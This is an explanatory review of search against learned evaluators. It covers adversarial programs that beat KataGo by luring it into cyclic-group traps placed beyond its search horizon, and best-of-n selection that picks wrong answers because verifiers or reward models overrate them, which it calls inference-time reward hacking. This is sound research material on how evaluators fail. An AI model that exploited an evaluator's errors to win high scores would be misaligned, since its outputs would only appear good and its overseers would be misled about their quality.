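# Does more search repair or worsen the exploitation of learned evaluators?

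## What does it mean to search against a learned evaluator?

In search against a learned evaluator, an AI system generates many options, scores them with a trained model, and uses the scores to choose one. Go programs choose moves this way, and language-model systems use it to pick one answer from hundreds of attempts at a maths problem. The trained model only approximates what its developers care about, so some of its scores are wrong. Researchers have found that more search sometimes exposes a wrong score, because the system follows up an option's consequences and finds that they don't match the score. They have also found that more search sometimes turns up an option whose score is far too high, and the system picks it because of that score.

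### Proposer, evaluator and search

In Go, the rules supply the options. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, reports about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. AlphaGo uses a *policy network*, a model that outputs a probability for each legal move, to focus its search on the few worth examining. In a language-model system, the proposer is the language model itself. Developers run it with some randomness so that each attempt comes out differently, and the number of possible answers has no practical limit.

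A *learned evaluator* is a trained model that scores a position, a partial solution or a finished answer. Its name in the literature depends on what the score represents.

A *value network* estimates the chance of winning, or the expected return, from a given state. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game. An earlier network, trained on many positions per game, had memorised results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. With the new data, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. These are averages over the kinds of position in the data, so the error can be larger on positions that ordinary play rarely reaches.

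A *verifier* judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. It can be a fixed check, such as a suite of unit tests for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics, or it can be learned. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built a learned verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, marked each solution right or wrong by its final number alone, and trained a second language model to output the probability that a solution is correct. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that a verifier accepts.

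A *reward model* predicts how good a response is, and is often trained on people's choices between two responses. The kinds of learned evaluator overlap. For example, Cobbe and colleagues' verifier gave a prediction after every word fragment of a solution, which they noted makes it also a value function over unfinished text.

Every evaluator's score should track something, such as the result of a game, the correctness of an answer, or the real return of a plan. We call this *true quality*.

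The search connects the proposer to the evaluator, and it has a *search budget*, a limit on how much it may examine per decision. Go programs spend theirs through *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. In AlphaGo it works like this:

1. The program walks down the tree from the current position. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of two terms, the average evaluation of everything already examined beneath that move and a bonus proportional to P/(1+N). P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N counts how often the search has gone through it, so neglected moves get their turn.
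2. When the walk arrives at a position outside the tree, the program adds it and evaluates it. AlphaGo mixed the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.
3. The evaluation travels back up the path. Every move on the path adds one to its count and takes the new number into its average.
4. Once the budget is gone, the program plays the move with the highest count.

One pass of this kind is a *visit*, and a Go program's search budget is usually measured in visits per move. In KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, visits include earlier search that still applies, according to its sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*. If KataGo searched 200 positions last turn and 50 of them remain relevant after the opponent's reply, a limit of 200 visits allows 150 new ones.

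Language-model systems often use a much simpler method called *best-of-n*. The system draws n answers, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) presents the whole algorithm in three lines. The algorithm never goes back to an answer after scoring it.

Cobbe and colleagues described their system as one that would "search against these verifiers at test time", meaning that the search uses the verifier's score as its target. An opponent can also search against somebody else's evaluator in a hostile sense, by looking for the places where it goes wrong. It matters a good deal which kind of search an experiment increases.

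### Who spends the budget

In the best-known Go experiments, both players in every game are programs that search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an *adversary*, a program meant only to beat one particular opponent by provoking its errors. That opponent was KataGo, here called the *attacked program* ("victim" in the paper). The adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. However, it could run KataGo's network on any position, and its tree search used that network to predict KataGo's likely replies.

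Both players search, and Wang and colleagues varied each player's visits while holding the other's fixed. Giving KataGo more visits made the exploit succeed less often, though the adversary still won most games when KataGo had ten million visits per move. Giving the adversary more than about 600 visits didn't help it further. The adversary used more computation in training than in search during the games. It found the weakness during that training, which took roughly 14% as much computation as KataGo's own.

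Best-of-n has no opponent, only a *selector* that draws n answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The search budget is n. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose until about 400 answers per problem and then began to fall. The selector picked bad answers from among ordinary samples because the verifier scored them highest, though nobody had written them to deceive it.

The two headline results don't directly contradict each other, because one concerns giving the attacked program more search while its attacker stays the same, and the other concerns giving a selector more candidates to maximise over. If anything, raising the number of candidates, n, resembles giving the extra search to the attacker, since a larger pool contains more of the evaluator's mistakes. The resemblance is loose, because training rewards the adversary for beating KataGo, while a selector picks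 up errors only as a by-product of looking for high scores.

But KataGo's search also selects for moves that its value network scores highly, and a bigger tree contains more positions that the network overrates. The two results don't contradict each other, because a different party had the search budget in each. That difference doesn't explain why the extra search helped KataGo and hurt the maths system.

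### Three outcomes

As the budget grows, true quality can keep rising towards the optimum (*repair*), level off below the optimum (*ceiling*), or peak and then fall (*decline*).

In theory, enough search would repair the exploitation of a learned evaluator in MCTS. Silver and colleagues note that with enough simulations, the evaluations converge to the values under perfect play. In Go, no practical number of simulations comes near that limit, because there are far too many possible games to search exhaustively.

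The labels are harder to apply than they seem because experiments only measure the curve up to some budget. A curve that is still rising at the largest budget tested is compatible with all three outcomes. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 answers per problem in most of their experiments. If they had stopped there, their data would have shown a steady gain and no sign of the fall beyond 400.

The definition of true quality also matters. In Go, it is the result against a given opponent, so KataGo can be far stronger than any human in normal play and still lose to a program that amateurs beat. In mathematics, a solution can reach the correct final number through a bad argument. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a blind audit of selected solutions with correct answers, only a small fraction of which had a defensible derivation.

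### Three measures that are easy to confuse

The most direct measure is the true quality of the system's final output. The terms "repair", "ceiling" and "decline" refer only to this quality.

A different measure is the gap between the evaluator's score for the chosen option and that option's true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treat this gap as the extent to which a search exploits a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used one large "gold" reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. They still had to put the scores on a common scale before measuring the gap, because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary.

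The third measure starts from *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Coverage is the success rate that a perfect selector would reach, so the *shortfall from coverage* is what imperfect selection costs. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the relation as a product: the probability of success equals the probability that a correct candidate exists, times the probability that the system selects it given that it exists. (Huang and colleagues use "coverage" for something else, a ratio that compares how likely a good policy and the base model are to produce the same response.)

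*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, with the accuracy of the single answer selected. The study used a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to generate up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The study tried several selection methods, including majority votes and a reward model, and the largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap between coverage and accuracy therefore grew from about 42 points to 57.

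Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this shortfall the "identifiability gap", since the model can produce the right answer but the system can't pick it out. Sampling alone doesn't close the gap. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that extra samples make a good candidate more likely to appear but no easier to recognise. Recognising one requires information from another source, such as the result of running the code, a proof check, or a trained reviewer with relevant knowledge of the task.

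A growing gap and a growing shortfall both look like bad news, and neither implies that answers are getting worse. An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose the true quality of a system's answers averages 50 points, and the evaluator's score is true quality plus independent random noise with an average of zero. Both follow bell curves, the scores have a standard deviation of 10, and true quality accounts for 60% of their variance. The system returns the top-scoring answer out of n. Averaged over many repetitions, and rounded, the results are these:

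| Answers drawn (n) | Score of chosen answer | True quality of chosen answer | Gap | Best true quality among the n | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 65 | 59 | 6 | 62 | 3 |
| 100 | 75 | 65 | 10 | 69 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 69 | 13 | 75 | 6 |

Quality here is a matter of degree, so the quality of the best answer in the batch replaces coverage. The gap and the shortfall both grow at every step, but the selected answer also gets better. A researcher who plotted only the gap would see exploitation of the evaluator steadily worsen and would miss the improvement in the answers.

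The arithmetic behind the table is a formula that Gao and colleagues give for this kind of error:

expected true quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With the invented numbers, the fraction is 0.6, so each further point of score brings 0.6 points of real quality, and the remaining 0.4 is noise that the search has selected for. The fraction is never negative, so noise of this sort can't make real quality decline, however large n becomes. Gao and colleagues did observe a decline in their experiments, and concluded that the noise in their reward models must have had a different distribution or that some other effect was at work.

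### Visits and samples

Visits and samples are different units of search, so the ten million visits that KataGo benefited from can't be compared directly with the 400 samples after which a maths system ran into trouble.

A visit adds one position to a tree and usually takes one pass through a network. Wang and colleagues estimate that ten million visits per move would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, or fewer than 3,000 visits a second. A sample is a complete attempt. By Brown and colleagues' approximation, a model with 8 billion parameters needs at least 16 billion arithmetic operations for every word fragment it writes, so a solution of 200 fragments takes more than 3 trillion. In their software-engineering tests, each sample was a session in which the model read and edited a code repository over many turns.

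Counting arithmetic operations would put visits and samples on a common scale of compute, but they also do different things. The legal moves in a Go position are fixed before the search begins. Most visits explore what follows from moves already under consideration, and a line that reaches the end of the game gets its value from the rules instead of the network. Each sample in best-of-n adds a new candidate and provides no information about the earlier ones. KataGo also gets its full search budget again on every turn, and a single blunder anywhere in a long game may be enough for the adversary to win, whereas best-of-n makes only one choice per problem.

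A comparison therefore has to consider what additional search does in each system. It may test a score the evaluator has already given, or it may create another opportunity for the same evaluator to make a mistake. Most real systems do both, and their evaluators make different kinds of mistakes. It is still unclear which features of the search and the evaluator determine whether a larger budget corrects the evaluator's errors, stops improving results, or makes them worse.

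## Why does search correct some misjudged Go positions and not others?

More search corrects a misjudged position when enough visits reach later positions that the network judges correctly. Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo by luring it into building a *cyclic group*, a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A search that stops short of the capture therefore collects thousands of evaluations that nearly all contain the same mistake.

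### What happens in one visit

KataGo's visits follow the same steps as AlphaGo's. On the way down the tree, the program scores each legal move with a rule called the PUCT formula:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation beneath the move, and P is the policy network's probability for it. N is the number of earlier visits to the position, n is the number of those that took this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. On the program's own turns, the walk takes the move with the highest score. All values are from the program's point of view, so on the opponent's turns the walk subtracts the second term instead of adding it and takes the move with the lowest total. The tree therefore models an opponent who plays whatever is worst for the program.

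An untried move has no average yet, so KataGo gives it the average of the position it would be played from, minus a penalty that grows with the total probability the policy network assigns to the moves already tried.

When the search reaches a position outside the tree, one run of the network gives a value for that position and probabilities for the next moves. If the game is over, the search uses the result under the rules instead. It adds the value to the averages along the path, and at the end it normally chooses the move with the most visits.

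Suppose only two moves matter, a blunder that the network scores at 0.99 and a sound move that it scores at 0.90. The policy network gives each a probability of 0.5, and c is 1. After 100 visits, about 70 have gone to the blunder and 30 to the sound move. After 10,000, the split is about 9,500 to 500. This concentration on the overrated move is useful because only visits beneath the blunder can expose it.

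### Why unlimited search would play perfectly

The exploration term in the formula keeps growing while a move gets no visits, because N rises and n stays the same. The search therefore eventually tries every legal line, even those to which the policy network gives very low probability. When a line reaches the end of the game, the rules determine its value. In the version of MCTS that Wang and colleagues describe, the network's evaluation of a position enters the averages once, but a finished game's result counts on every visit. With enough visits, real results outweigh the network's estimates. A growing share of visits also goes to each side's best replies, so the averages approach the values under perfect play.

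Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^172 possible positions in Go, and their largest search used 10^9 visits. In a tree of that size, most lines stop at unfinished games, where the value still comes from the network. So feasible search moves the network's judgement a few moves into the future. This usually helps in Go: KataGo's rating in games between its own versions rises roughly with the logarithm of its visits. (It doesn't have to help. In some constructed games, looking further ahead makes decisions worse, an effect called game-tree pathology.)

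Even a small search can completely remove some shallow exploits. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing when a second pass would end the game with KataGo behind on points. The trap is two moves deep and ends in a finished game, so a search quickly reaches the final position, where the rules determine who won. The adversary won nearly every game when KataGo played without search, but none once KataGo had 32 visits per move.

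### How a refutation outweighs a wrong score

Reaching a refutation once isn't enough to change the program's move. In the example, suppose lines that refute the blunder count as 0 and all other lines after it still count as 0.99. If a share f of the blunder's visits reach a refutation, its average is 0.99 × (1 − f). This falls below 0.90 only when f exceeds 1 − 0.90/0.99, or about 9%.

The delay can be long. Suppose the search finds the refutation after 10,000 visits, when the blunder already has about 9,500 evaluations of 0.99. Even if every later visit to the blunder goes straight to the refutation, about 950 more are needed to lower its average to 0.90. The sound move has only 500 visits at that point and has to overtake the blunder's total, which happens at roughly 21,000 visits overall. A program limited to 20,000 visits would therefore still play the blunder, even though it found the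 refutation halfway through its search.

Averaging prevents a single outlying evaluation from changing the decision, but it also makes the search slow to respond when one line does determine whether a move works. At first, the refutation looks like any other line because the network also scores the positions along it at 0.99. Once it starts to lower the average, the search selects it more often on the opponent's turns, and its share of visits rises quickly.

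### Depth and width

The number of visits needed to reach the refutation depends on how deep it lies and how many alternatives compete with it at each step. Depth is measured in *plies*, where one ply is one move by one player. If the search seriously considers about three moves at each position (an *effective branching factor* of 3), a refutation 8 plies deep is one of 3^8, or about 6,600, lines. Doubling the depth to 16 plies squares the number of lines, to about 43 million.

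The effective branching factor depends largely on the policy network. Under the PUCT formula, moves with equal values receive visits in proportion to their probabilities, P. Three moves with a probability of one third each give a branching factor of 3. But if the policy network gives each move of a refutation only 1%, about one visit in a million follows a refutation three plies long. A shallow trap can therefore take as many visits to find as a deep one.

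The attacked program can also delay the capture. Go positions often contain threats that the opponent must answer at once but that don't change the outcome. Each such exchange adds two plies before the capture, and the network scores the resulting position as high as before. On the program's turns, the walk takes the move with the highest total, so it tends to choose these delaying moves because the network still misjudges the positions that follow. Game programmers call this the *horizon effect*, in which a program fails to detect a loss because it has postponed it beyond the end of its search.

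A loss can be postponed for many moves. In one game, a Go expert who co-wrote the adversarial study played the cyclic attack himself against a KataGo-based bot. The bot's ring could no longer be saved at move 189, but it wasn't captured until nearly 40 moves later.

### The same positions with more search

KataGo loses less often to a fixed adversary when it searches more, but Wang and colleagues point out that this could have causes other than better judgement. Their adversary predicts KataGo's replies using only KataGo's policy network, and these predictions get less accurate as KataGo searches more. A KataGo that searches much more is also an unfamiliar opponent for an adversary that trained against versions with less search. More search might also make KataGo less likely to build rings without judging them any better.

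To avoid these confounders, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and searched one position from each again with more visits. The expert picked the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and favoured positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, though some moves were neither because they only postponed the decision. In a similar test, the researchers searched six positions in which the capture came just three moves after the decisive error.

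| Visits | Ten lost positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six three-move traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

No adversary takes part in these searches, so the improvement can't come from an opponent's bad predictions. The improvement wasn't entirely steady, because in one of the ten positions KataGo ranked a correct move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and a correct one again at 250,000.

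The samples are small, and KataGo misjudges every position at 1,600 visits because the positions were selected from games it went on to lose. MCTS in KataGo also has some randomness, so KataGo might have judged a few of the positions correctly in a second search of the same size. The expert also chose the last moment when KataGo could still avoid the capture, so the capture is as few moves away as possible, which is the easiest case for search.

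The three-move traps are the hardest result to explain by depth alone. With a branching factor of 3, a three-ply trap involves 27 lines, yet KataGo solved none of the traps with 5,000 visits. It failed to solve one with a million visits but solved it with 2.5 million. Three plies would use up a million visits only if the effective branching factor were around 100. KataGo's search must have used most of its visits on other moves, or needed a great many visits to outweigh the network's scores after it reached the capture. It also had to find the saving move, because refuting the natural move doesn't identify one that works.

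Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a billion visits, far more than is practical in play, on each of five positions. As before, each position was KataGo's last chance to win, this time in randomly chosen games it had lost at a million visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five. If those traps were around eight plies deep, an effective branching factor of 13 or 14 would be enough for a search that size to miss them. Five positions are too few to give a failure rate, especially since all of them came from games KataGo had already lost, but they do show that some of the adversary's traps still work after a thousandfold increase in search.

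### Do adversaries learn to hide beyond the search?

Training pushes an adversary towards deeper traps. Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against early versions of KataGo without search, then against the strongest version, raising its search budget in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. Before most of these increases, the adversary had to win more than 75% of its games. Once KataGo had enough visits to avoid a trap, that trap stopped winning games, so further training favoured traps that KataGo still fell into.

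The expert's reading of games from different stages of training fits this. About 40% of the way through, the adversary captured large groups that KataGo could have saved until the very last move. These attacks worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary later settled on capturing rings, which at first also rarely worked against 4,096 visits. When it did work, there were at least three moves between the decisive error and the capture. Towards the end of training, this distance grew and the adversary began to win consistently against more search. The expert looked at only five games per opponent at each stage, so this is closer to an informed impression than a measurement.

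The researchers also measured the depth of the traps directly. They sampled 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 at ten million, and counted the moves from the decisive error to the fastest capture, including any delaying moves KataGo played. The mean was 6.36 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.36 at ten million (p = 0.014). Six of the traps at 1,600 visits were only three moves deep, while none at ten million was under five.

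However, the comparison changes both the amount of search and the adversary. The low-search games came from an earlier version that had trained against at most 256 visits, and the high-search games came from the finished one. The comparison also includes only games that the adversary won. If ten million visits let KataGo escape the shallowest traps, the remaining wins will be deeper on average even if the adversary has learned nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect can't be large because the adversary won about 77% of the high-search games, but it could explain over half of the observed difference. If trap depths follow a bell curve with the low-search mean and spread, and KataGo escapes exactly the shallowest 23%, the mean of the rest rises by about 1.1 moves. Although this is the extreme case, it makes the measurement weaker evidence of learning than the p-value suggests.

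The size of the difference is also puzzling. KataGo's budget was 6,250 times larger in the high-search games, enough to search about eight plies deeper at a branching factor of 3, yet the traps were only two moves deeper. Some of the low-search traps may have been deeper than necessary, since three moves were sometimes enough. The high-search traps were probably also wider, since the expert found those positions more complex, with more plausible moves to consider. "Beyond the horizon" therefore has to mean beyond what the search budget can reach, and depth is only one reason a trap can be out of reach.

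Training an adversary against more search doesn't always produce a trap that outlasts the search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against versions of KataGo that had already been trained on cyclic attacks. One adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. This attack became much less effective as KataGo's search budget grew. Another adversary attacked rings while leaving many of its own stones one move from capture. It won 81% of games against 512 visits, but its training stalled at a 4% win rate against 4,096. Other cyclic attacks still won about half their games at 65,536 visits. An adversary can learn a trap that outlasts the search only if the network has an error that persists long enough, and even errors about rings vary in how long they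 persist.

### One mistake repeated through the tree

Averaging works well on independent errors. If 100 evaluations each have a random error of about 0.1, their average is off by only about 0.01. If all 100 have the same error of 0.1, their average is also off by 0.1, and adding a million more evaluations with that error doesn't reduce it.

Errors about cyclic groups, whose stones form a ring, tend to be shared by many positions in the search tree. Wang and colleagues constructed pairs of positions in which changing the colour of one or two stones breaks the ring. The change doesn't affect the best next moves or the fate of any group, and it shifts the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently. The error depends on the ring, so positions in the tree tend to have it for as long as they contain the ring.

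Tseng and colleagues report a suggestion from KataGo's developer that the network judges whether a group is safe using a local procedure that fails on large rings. A comment under the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* gives a reason why training would not fix this. Small rings are common and easy to recognise, whereas large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and judging them correctly would take a more complicated procedure and more of the network's capacity.

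The local procedure might have come from the convolutional design of KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. Even at 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary they had adapted to it. Convolution is therefore an unlikely cause. Self-play training remains a possible one, since a program that plays only itself may rarely encounter these positions.

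Experiments in much smaller games support that suspicion. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, the self-play method that KataGo builds on, in games simple enough to check its evaluations against the true result. AlphaZero learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly with search, but its network still made severe errors in about 4% of legal positions, such as confidently predicting a loss in a won position. The errors were largest in positions that seldom or never came up in training, and they almost disappeared when the researchers started training games from random positions.

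In many of the misjudged positions, the policy network still picked the winning move. AlphaZero's training rewards accurate values and accurate move probabilities separately and has no term that makes them agree. Grupen and colleagues conclude that search hides the disagreement. This is easy to understand in tic-tac-toe, where games last at most nine plies and a short search soon reaches finished games, whose results follow from the rules. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that, in the same kind of experiment, AlphaZero's results dropped considerably when it played without search, from its policy network alone.

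Grupen and colleagues also looked for errors in larger games by making AlphaZero play the move that its search rated lowest. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, they found 52,768 different endgame positions with large value errors. They suspect that the same weakness causes the exploits in Go, but they didn't test Go.

Cyclic positions look harder for search to correct than positions where only the value network is wrong. KataGo's value network rates the ring of stones as safe with high confidence, and when KataGo plays from its policy network without search, the adversary wins every game. A good policy network can direct visits to the line that disproves a bad value estimate. When both networks are wrong about the same ring, search has to find that line mainly through its exploration term, which gives very few visits to moves the policy network rates as unlikely.

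## Does best-of-n accuracy fall as n grows?

Best-of-n accuracy falls in some experiments and not in others, even on the same benchmark. Unlike KataGo's search, best-of-n never revisits a score. A larger batch is more likely to contain a high-scoring wrong answer, but also a high-scoring correct one, so only measurement can show which effect is larger at a given n.

### The first measured fall

Cobbe and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, using GPT-3 models with 6 billion parameters as both generator and verifier. Accuracy rose until about 400 answers per problem and then fell. They plotted the fall but did not state its size, and suggested that a large enough search finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

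Even after fine-tuning, the generator solved only about 21% of problems in a single attempt, so a batch of 400 answers contained roughly 300 wrong ones on average. The verifier had trained on the same kind of problem and on answers from the same generator, but with only 100 answers per problem. An error that occurs once in several hundred attempts at a problem would usually be missing from those 100. Similar errors on other problems, among the roughly 750,000 training answers in all, may have made up for this, since accuracy kept rising as n grew well past 100.

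Cobbe and colleagues also chose the final result by a vote among the highest-ranked answers. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 answers, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. This fits their explanation, because a vote reduces the influence of a single wrong answer at the top of the ranking. It's weak evidence, though, since a larger batch also contains more correct answers to include in the vote.

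### Curves that did not fall

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe and colleagues (2023) went well past 400 answers per problem, on harder problems, and reported no overall fall in accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-4's base model to write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. They then drew 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and compared two verifiers. One was trained on final answers alone, much like the GSM8K verifier. The other was trained on roughly 800,000 labels from people who marked the individual steps of about 75,000 solutions, up to the first mistake in each. It scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct.

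With the step-trained verifier, best-of-1,860 solved 78.2% of the problems, and its lead over the other verifier widened as n grew. It still accepted some wrong answers, including one in which the generator counted only half the ways two people can exchange balls of the same colour. Accuracy can keep rising despite such errors if additional samples produce good solutions to other problems faster than they produce convincing bad ones.

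The step labels may explain the better result, but so may the choice of solutions to label. Over ten rounds, Lightman and colleagues scored new solutions with their current verifier, had people label the incorrect solutions it rated highest, and retrained it on those labels. The training data therefore contained many of the errors that best-of-n would otherwise have selected.

Smaller experiments tested the two ingredients separately. Step labels gave better best-of-500 accuracy than outcome labels on the same sets of solutions, and choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. These results show gains in accuracy, but they don't establish which ingredient, if either, kept accuracy from falling as n grew.

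Lightman and colleagues divided problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them. On the easiest fifth, the outcome-trained verifier's accuracy fell slightly as n grew, while the step-trained verifier's did not. On easy problems, even a small batch almost always contains a correct answer, so more samples can do little good, but they can still add a wrong answer with a higher score. The hardest problems gained the most from additional samples.

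An average over all problems can hide a fall in accuracy on the easy ones. Suppose that as n grows, accuracy falls from 98% to 96% on the easiest fifth of problems, rises from 20% to 30% on the hardest fifth, and stays the same on the rest. The average rises by 1.6 points. With the same verifier and generator, a benchmark made up mostly of easy problems would show a fall.

Brown and colleagues sampled further still, up to 10,000 answers per problem. In addition to the small Llama-3 model on MATH, they tested a version with 70 billion parameters, and they gave both models 128 problems from GSM8K. Their reward model, ArmoRM, was ready-made and ranked highly for reasoning on a public leaderboard. Accuracy levelled off at around 100 answers, while coverage went on to exceed 95%. (Their abstract puts the start of the plateau at several hundred answers, which suggests how hard it is to say where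 a plateau begins.)

Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 gave the small model its first correct answer on about 20 of the 128 MATH problems, but the best selection method solved only about one more. Brown and colleagues also read 105 correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. So at least on GSM8K, most correct answers weren't lucky guesses that no verifier could have recognised.

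Plain best-of-n may not have been flat there. The gain of about one problem is the largest among three methods, two of which used voting, so best-of-n with the reward model could have gained less or lost slightly. On 128 problems, a single answer changes the accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Falls in the 2025 and 2026 baselines

More recent papers more often report a fall in accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n on GSM8K with several generators, using OASST, an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, to choose the answers. As n grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising.

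The most detailed recent figures come from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They ran plain best-of-n with n from 1 to 512 as a baseline for a modified selection rule, using answers generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell with all three reward models they tried, which were OASST and two small Skywork models. With OASST, the best of the three, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512.

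They also used OASST on two harder sets of questions. Accuracy dropped from a best of 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from a best of 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. The best value can come from any n, including 1, so these figures don't show that accuracy rose before it fell.

Part of the loss may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues show an example in which the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 is long, wrong and missing the marker that the prompt requires before the final number. This answer would be wrong in any format, because it halves the wrong person's laundry and gets 50 pounds instead of 100. But if the automatic grading depends on the marker, it would also count a correct answer without one as wrong.

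The low accuracies make this more plausible. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice, so guessing should score much higher than 1.7%. On MATH-500, even the peak of 11.5% is far below the about 41% that Brown and colleagues got on MATH problems with an older, though larger, Llama model.

In the BigBench-Hard batches, the reward model ranked worse answers above acceptable ones. When Yu and colleagues ignored it and selected answers that looked typical of the generator's GSM8K responses, accuracy at n = 512 was 22.1%. It's unclear how many of the worse answers had bad reasoning and how many only had the wrong format, which would probably be easier to fix.

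Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, followed Gao and colleagues in measuring quality with a "gold" reward model instead of correct answers. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 general instructions. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's choices between two responses. In half of the training conditions, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

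In some of these runs, the gold score rose and then fell as n grew. The main results cover only selected runs with noisy labels, so they don't show how often the score falls in general. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the relation between score and quality among the top-scoring responses. A fall in that test confirms that such an error is enough to cause one, but it is little evidence of how often real reward models have the error.

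Khalaf and colleagues also argue that a best-of-n curve can change direction at most once, so that a fall never reverses. Their theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is correct only if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. Accuracy is then 41% at n = 1, 63% at n = 4, 27% at n = 30, 69% at n = 300 and 5% at n = 3,000. Real evaluators are unlikely to be this odd, but accuracy that falls up to the largest n tested could still rise beyond it.

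### Uncertainty at the largest n

Generating a new batch of answers for every point on a curve would take a lot of compute, so researchers often generate one large pool per problem and estimate accuracy at smaller values of n from random subsets of it. Brown and colleagues drew 100 subsets of each size from their 10,000 answers, then plotted the mean and standard deviation across subsets.

This works well when n is a small fraction of the pool. A pool of 10,000 contains 100 separate batches of 100, so a few unusual answers have little effect on the average. But it contains only two separate batches of 5,000 and one of 10,000. At 10,000, every subset is the whole pool, so the standard deviation across subsets is zero and the error bars vanish, even though the estimate depends on a single batch.

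Lightman and colleagues show the spread only for n up to 1,000, out of 1,860 solutions. At n = 1,000, two random subsets share over half their solutions, so the spread understates how much the result would change with a new pool of solutions.

A single answer can even produce what looks like a gradual decline. Imagine a problem for which the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers is wrong and the next few hundred are all correct. The wrong answer wins whenever it's in the subset:

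| n | Chance that the subset contains the wrong answer | Estimated accuracy on this problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% |

On a benchmark of 128 problems, five such answers would lower the curve by almost four points, with most of the drop between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000. A fresh pool might contain none of them. The decline looks smooth because neighbouring points reuse the same answers, so its smoothness isn't evidence that it would happen again. A lucky correct answer at the top of the ranking can create an equally smooth rise.

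The size of this error depends on the number of problems. Suppose that at the largest n, half the problems are secure, and a new pool would give a correct choice 50% of the time on each of the others. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is then about 3.1 points with 128 problems, 1.6 points with 500 and 1.1 points with 1,000. Under these assumptions, Brown and colleagues' data couldn't distinguish a plateau from a rise or fall of two or three points at 10,000 answers.

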